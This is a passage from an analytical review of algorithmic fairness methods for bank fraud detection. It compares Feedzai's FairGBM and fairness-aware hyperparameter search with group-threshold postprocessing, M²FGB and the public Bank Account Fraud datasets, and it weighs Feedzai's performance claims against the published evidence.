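The rows for α = 0.95 give the better estimate of how much performance a bank that cares mostly about fraud would lose under the constraint. Recall falls by 0.7 points, so the bank misses less than one extra fraud in every 100, while the fairness score more than doubles. Feedzai's statement that FairGBM works "without sacrificing predictive performance" is therefore nearly true on this dataset.

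The invented batch has 2,200 older and 7,700 younger honest applicants, with the older group at a disadvantage and 495 wrongful refusals allowed. At a fairness score of 36%, the model would wrongly refuse about 219 older people and 276 younger ones. At 80.2%, it would wrongly refuse about 130 older people and 365 younger ones.

The rows for α = 0.75 partly compare the two papers. The LightGBM baseline was chosen from ordinary models trained with random hyperparameters, using a weighted sum of recall and fairness. FairRS did nearly the same in 2021, but it also considered other types of model and weighted the two goals equally. FairGBM, chosen by the same rule, was 20.9 points fairer than the LightGBM model and caught 4.8 more frauds in every 100. A search limited to ordinary models has to give up a lot of recall to find a fair one, and training with constraints produced models that the search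 could not reach.

EG is missing from the fraud results because it outputs only yes or no. Bringing it to a 5% false positive rate would require overturning some of its decisions at random, which the authors thought would make the comparison unfair. That is reasonable, but it means FairGBM was not compared with its strongest competitor on the data that matter most to Feedzai. The remaining competitors did badly. In the preprint's version of the test, one of EG's simpler relatives, a grid search over multipliers, reached a fairness score of 99.9% but caught only 28% of frauds. The other, which draws the multipliers at random, caught 39%.

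These results all come from the best of many configurations. FairGBM's models varied more in performance than LightGBM's on the census data, and their recall and fairness both varied widely on the fraud data, so a single training run could easily do worse than the reported results. In the software's documentation, Cruz and colleagues call FairGBM a research project whose default settings are less robust than LightGBM's, and they urge users to tune the multiplier learning rate along with the usual hyperparameters. A company that adopts FairGBM still needs a search like the one in the 2021 paper.

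## 2023–2026: how the methods were tested, used and criticised

The strongest challenge to both papers came from their first author, Cruz. By 2023 he was at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, working with Moritz Hardt, who had helped to introduce postprocessing for equal error rates in 2016. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, which did not involve Belém, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether more elaborate fairness methods beat postprocessing and found that none did. A company could do as well or better by taking its most accurate model and setting a separate decision threshold for each group.

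The FairGBM paper cited the possible weakness of postprocessing as a reason to build fairness into training. Cruz later reported that this weakness did not show up on real data.

### Comparing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt paired four ordinary types of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods, including FairGBM and exponentiated gradient. Not every pairing is possible, so this gave 20 methods, counting the four ordinary models on their own. They trained each with 50 random hyperparameter configurations, for a total of 1,000 models per experiment.

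The main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and compared four racial groups. The researchers repeated them with only the two largest groups, then added a survey of medical care with 49,075 records. They targeted equalized odds, measuring unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either true or false positive rate.

They argue that earlier comparisons put postprocessing at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers usually required postprocessing to equalize error rates exactly but let rival methods equalize them approximately, which reduces accuracy less. Researchers also applied the methods to different underlying models, so a new method built on a strong model can look better than postprocessing applied to a weak one, even if the new method itself adds nothing.

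### How unprocessing works

Unprocessing deals with the second problem by removing the effect of a fairness method from a finished model. Suppose an ordinary model A has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 0.30 between groups, while a FairGBM model B has 80% and 0.05 (invented figures). Neither is better on both measures, so the researchers keep B's scores but choose new thresholds for each group that maximize accuracy regardless of fairness. If B then reaches 81.5%, still below A's 82%, A's scores are the better starting point, and postprocessing A to a gap of 0.05 should give higher accuracy than B's original 80%.

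The full procedure had four steps:

1. Train all 1,000 models on the training data.
2. Unprocess every model on the validation data and pick the one with the highest accuracy.
3. For that single model, find the most accurate group thresholds at each permitted gap, from zero upwards in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

Exact equalized odds can require deciding some cases at random, because one threshold per group may not equalize both error rates. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a program that also finds the best thresholds for approximate equality. In their example, allowing a gap of 0.05 removed the need for random decisions.

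### What the comparison found

FairGBM and EG were the best of the five fairness methods, and neither consistently beat the other. But in all 11 experiments, postprocessing the single most accurate model matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals were wide on the small medical dataset.

When the researchers unprocessed FairGBM and EG models on the income data, their results largely overlapped with those of ordinary boosted trees. This suggests that the constraints had mostly changed the models' cutoff for each group and done little to improve the underlying scores. Postprocessing also lets a company choose its level of fairness after training, whereas the FairGBM models varied widely in how well they met their constraints.

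In three of the five main census experiments, the most accurate model after unprocessing combined boosted trees with a fairness method, though that method was never FairGBM or exponentiated gradient (EG). Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may have scored better because they used more computing time. FairGBM added relatively little to the training time of boosted trees, while EG took ten to a hundred times as long. Finding the thresholds usually takes a few seconds once the model has scored the data.

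The experiments also tested the 2021 approach indirectly, as the researchers intended. Each task had 200 ordinary models with random hyperparameters, the kind of pool a fairness-aware search would choose from, and none beat the postprocessed model. The experiments did not include Fairband itself, and a longer search might have found better candidates. Still, the result means that a company able to set group thresholds afterwards should search for the most accurate model, as an ordinary search already does.

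### Would thresholds work for the bank?

Cruz and Hardt used no fraud data and measured accuracy, which is almost meaningless when 99% of applications are legitimate. Their result therefore does not show that postprocessing would beat FairGBM at the bank's 5% limit.

There is good theoretical reason to expect it to do well, though. The bank could set separate thresholds for applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or more, so that each blocks 5% of the honest applicants in its group. On the data used to set the thresholds, the overall false positive rate would be 5% and the fairness score 100%. The bank would not need to make any decisions at random, because predictive equality involves only one error rate. If the scores correctly rank the applicants within each age group by their probability of fraud, no other method can catch more fraud at those rates, because each threshold blocks the riskiest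 applicants first.

Real scores are imperfect, so FairGBM could still outperform postprocessing by ranking applicants better. Cruz and Hardt also acknowledge theoretical cases in which postprocessing is far from the best choice, and they expect it to work best when the original scores are close to the true probabilities. A bank's model has so few frauds to learn from that its scores may be further from those probabilities than a census model's. The experiment would take little compute to run on the fraud data, and its absence is the most obvious gap in the evidence for FairGBM.

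The practical obstacle is that the bank must use each applicant's age when it decides. Two people with the same score could get different decisions because one is 49 and the other 50. FairGBM avoids this explicit unequal treatment because it needs the age groups only during training.

None of these experiments can settle whether a lender may lawfully set thresholds by age. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, note that European anti-discrimination law is hard to turn into a fixed numerical rule because it depends on context and interpretation. They also warn against borrowing the American "four-fifths rule", under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. That rule applies only to a narrow area of employment law, so a fairness score above 80% doesn't make a fraud model lawful.

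### Equal errors or fewer errors

Some critics also reject the goal of equal error rates, which postprocessing and FairGBM share. Suppose a model wrongly blocks 10% of honest older applicants and 3.5% of honest younger ones. If the bank raises the younger group's rate to 7% by blocking more of them, the fairness score doubles from 35% to 70%, but no older applicant is better off.

Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, built a boosting method around this objection. They propose reducing the error of the worst-off group instead of the gap between groups. Their method minimizes

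$$(1-w)\,L(f) + w\,\max_a L_a(f)$$

where $L(f)$ is the average loss over everybody, $L_a(f)$ is the average loss in group $a$, and $w$ sets how much the worst-off group counts. In every round, the program shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and the next tree concentrates more on their errors. A group's weight never becomes negative, as it can in FairGBM.

At $w=1$, an ideal solution has the lowest possible worst-group loss, so no group has a higher loss under it than under a model with equal loss in every group. Pereira and colleagues take this guarantee from earlier work. For example, if some model has a loss of 0.4 in every group, the ideal solution's loss can't exceed 0.4 in any group. The guarantee covers the loss used in training and doesn't automatically carry over to wrongful refusals of new applicants.

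The objection is weaker for Feedzai's bank, where the overall rate is limited to 5%. With the invented split of 2,200 older and 7,700 younger honest applicants, raising the younger group's rate to 7% would bring the overall rate to 7.7%, above the limit. Once the overall rate reaches the limit, the younger group's rate can rise only if the older group's falls. The census tasks had no such limit, so a gap there could close entirely at one group's expense.

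### FairGBM against M²FGB

Pereira and colleagues compared FairGBM with M²FGB on four datasets: German Credit, COMPAS, ACSIncome and ENEM, which contains Brazilian students' exam results. They defined four or eight groups in each dataset, usually by combining two attributes such as race and gender. In the main test they scored models on accuracy and on the true positive rate of the worst-off group. FairGBM did not beat M²FGB on any dataset.

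That measure favours M²FGB, which directly optimizes the worst-off group's result, while FairGBM is designed to close the gap between groups. It also rewards models that predict "positive" for everybody, since they get a perfect true positive rate in every group. The selection procedure chose such models on three of the datasets once fairness counted for more than half of the score. FairGBM had better worst-group accuracy than M²FGB on German Credit but worse on ENEM and ACSIncome.

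German Credit is the only lending dataset in the comparison, and the result on it is very weak evidence of FairGBM's value to a modern bank. The dataset covers 1,000 customers from 1973 to 1975, and the smallest group has 78 people in the training data. Pereira and colleagues defined the groups partly by gender, but Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Turning the Tables* that a customer's sex can't be recovered from the dataset's codes.

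The training times are more informative. The table gives the average time to train the best-performing models, as a multiple of LightGBM's time.

| Dataset | FairGBM | M²FGB |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| COMPAS | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| ENEM | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| ACSIncome | 1.0 | 2.3 |

FairGBM was faster on all four, partly because it is written in C++, as Pereira and colleagues note. It was sometimes faster than LightGBM, presumably because the selected models had different hyperparameters. Two older methods that also protect the worst-off group took 11 to 42 times as long as LightGBM. These independent results support the claim that FairGBM is fast.

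### What an automated search can't decide

Weerts and colleagues reviewed the wider field of automated search for fair models, including the 2021 paper. They credit these searches with fitting into the work companies already do and handling many types of model and definitions of fairness. They also prefer searches that reveal a range of trade-offs to those that impose a fixed limit in advance, which supports Cruz and colleagues' position against Perrone and colleagues.

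But they conclude that "fairness cannot be automated". A search only chooses among models, while much of the harm comes from decisions made before or after that stage. For example, a city could use machine learning to detect fraud in welfare applications, or to find people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied. A hyperparameter search does not address that choice, or what happens after a model flags somebody. A bank might help honest customers more by asking flagged applicants for more proof of identity, instead of refusing them, than by using a fairer model.

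Weerts and colleagues also worry that people will trust a tool's output too readily. A company might accept its recommended model without checking whether the tool measured the right thing. FB-auto carries this risk because it even chooses how to weigh fairness against performance for the user.

Their other concern is measurement. Protected groups are often small, which makes their error rates noisy, so a model that looks like a good compromise on validation data may not be one on new data. FB-auto's large drop in fairness on COMPAS in the 2020 experiments is an example. They also refuse to endorse using existing benchmark datasets to claim progress in fairness. By that standard, the 2021 results on Adult and COMPAS show only that the search works as an optimizer, and most of the evidence about real decisions has to come from the bank data.

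### Why the trade-off depends on the data

Two studies by Feedzai researchers help to explain where the age gap in the bank data comes from. Cruz is a co-author of both. In the first, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, use a formula from earlier work by Alexandra Chouldechova, which holds within any group:

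$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

Here $p$ is the group's fraud rate, and precision is the share of blocked applicants who are fraudsters. If a model has the same precision and recall in two groups with fraud rates of 1% and 2%, the second group's false positive rate is about twice the first's. The fairness score is then about 49%, even though the model catches the same share of fraudsters in both groups.

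Jesus and colleagues report roughly those fraud rates for younger and older applicants in Feedzai's data. They suggest that fraudsters pretend to be older because banks offer older customers larger credit lines, which makes honest older applicants look riskier. The ordinary LightGBM model selected mainly for recall had a fairness score of 36%, so the difference in fraud rates could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it.

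To see how other patterns affect fairness, Pombal and colleagues added artificial columns to the real account-opening data, including an invented protected attribute with groups A and B. They made ten versions of each pattern and trained six types of model without any fairness constraint. The table shows the results for group A at an overall false positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the data | Result for group A |
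|---|---|
| A is much larger than B | Fair on average, but results vary widely between versions |
| A has a higher fraud rate | More honest people blocked, more fraudsters caught |
| Fraud is harder to recognize in A | More honest people blocked, fewer fraudsters caught |
| Training data label some honest members of A as fraudsters | More honest people blocked |

For the second pattern, hiding the protected attribute from the model or equalizing the fraud rates in the training data was enough to balance the error rates. For the third, hiding the attribute widened the gap in wrongful refusals, and random forests, the fairest models under the other patterns, became the least fair. A bank therefore can't assume that a model or method that worked on one portfolio will work on another. Pombal and colleagues did not test FairGBM or Fairband, so how well either works under these patterns is unknown.

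### Public data for testing fraud models

In the second study, Jesus and colleagues released the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six artificial datasets of one million applications each, which let outsiders work on the problem. They thanked Belém, among others, for contributions to the work. To create the datasets, they added noise to real applications to protect privacy, trained a generative model on the result, and sampled new applications from it. The datasets' eight-month span and monthly fraud rates match those of the data in the FairGBM paper, which suggests that both came from the same source.

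Their description also makes missing labels for rejected applicants less of a concern, because the bank had done little screening beforehand beyond applying legal checks, such as money-laundering rules, and requiring applicants to be adults living in the country. The data therefore cover almost everyone who could have opened an account. The problem returns once a fraud model goes live, because the bank then has no labels for the people the model blocks.

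Jesus and colleagues trained 100 ordinary LightGBM models on each dataset. On the basic version, the best-performing models had fairness scores of around 30%, meaning they blocked honest older applicants more than three times as often as honest younger ones. Many models were fairer on a version where both groups had the same fraud rate. The researchers were surprised that models were no less fair on a version where one group's fraud rate was about five times the other's than they were on the basic version.

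These datasets would suit a comparison of FairGBM, Fairband and group thresholds at a 5% false positive rate. Jesus and colleagues left fairness methods for others to test. They advise against using models trained on the artificial data to screen real customers, because fraud changes quickly and differs from bank to bank.

Outside Feedzai, there has been little work on fairness in fraud detection. Kamalaruban (2024) presents *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* as the first fairness audit of models that screen payments. The audit used public synthetic data and found that removing gender from the inputs did not reduce bias, probably because other features were correlated with gender.

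### Feedzai's claims and the evidence of live use

Feedzai's own statements have become more confident. Pedro Bizarro, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, co-authored both papers. In his presentation *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*, which includes a questionnaire dated September 2025, he says that people long assumed they had to choose between fairness and performance, "but that is not the case anymore".

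The FairGBM results nearly support this on one bank's data, but they don't support it as a general rule. FB-auto lost more recall for its gain in fairness, and the size of the loss depends on the patterns in the data. Jesus and colleagues write that a drop of a few percentage points in performance often means millions in fraud losses.

In his presentation, Bizarro lists FairGBM and fairness-aware hyperparameter search among the techniques that Feedzai applies. This fits with Belém's earlier remark about seeing FairGBM reach production. But he names no bank that uses either method and gives no customer figures from before and after either was introduced. There appears to be no public evidence of how either method performs in live use.

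All the published fraud results for the two methods come from past applications, so they can't show how fraudsters would respond to a new model. Feedzai has also found that tools can disappoint in practice. In an experiment Bizarro describes, fraud analysts who were given explanations of a model's scores worked faster but made less accurate decisions than with the transaction data alone.

### The software

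In the FairGBM documentation, Cruz and colleagues tell commercial users to contact Feedzai. The team maintains compatibility only with Linux, although a container image lets people run FairGBM on other systems.

The Python Package Index lists version 0.9.14 of FairGBM. On that page, Cruz and colleagues still ask users to cite the 2022 preprint, while the project's main page cites the conference paper. This suggests that the team released this version before the paper was accepted and has not updated the package since.

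Researchers have nevertheless used FairGBM. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit for fairness experiments that includes the Bank Account Fraud datasets and 15 methods, one of which is FairGBM. The toolkit also tunes hyperparameters and plots the Pareto frontier, so users can apply the main idea of the 2021 paper without Fairband. Several of the toolkit's developers work at Feedzai, so its inclusion of FairGBM is weak evidence of wider adoption. Better evidence comes from Pereira and colleagues at the University of Campinas in Brazil, who used FairGBM as a baseline for their own method and borrowed the weighted score that the Feedzai team had used to choose among models.
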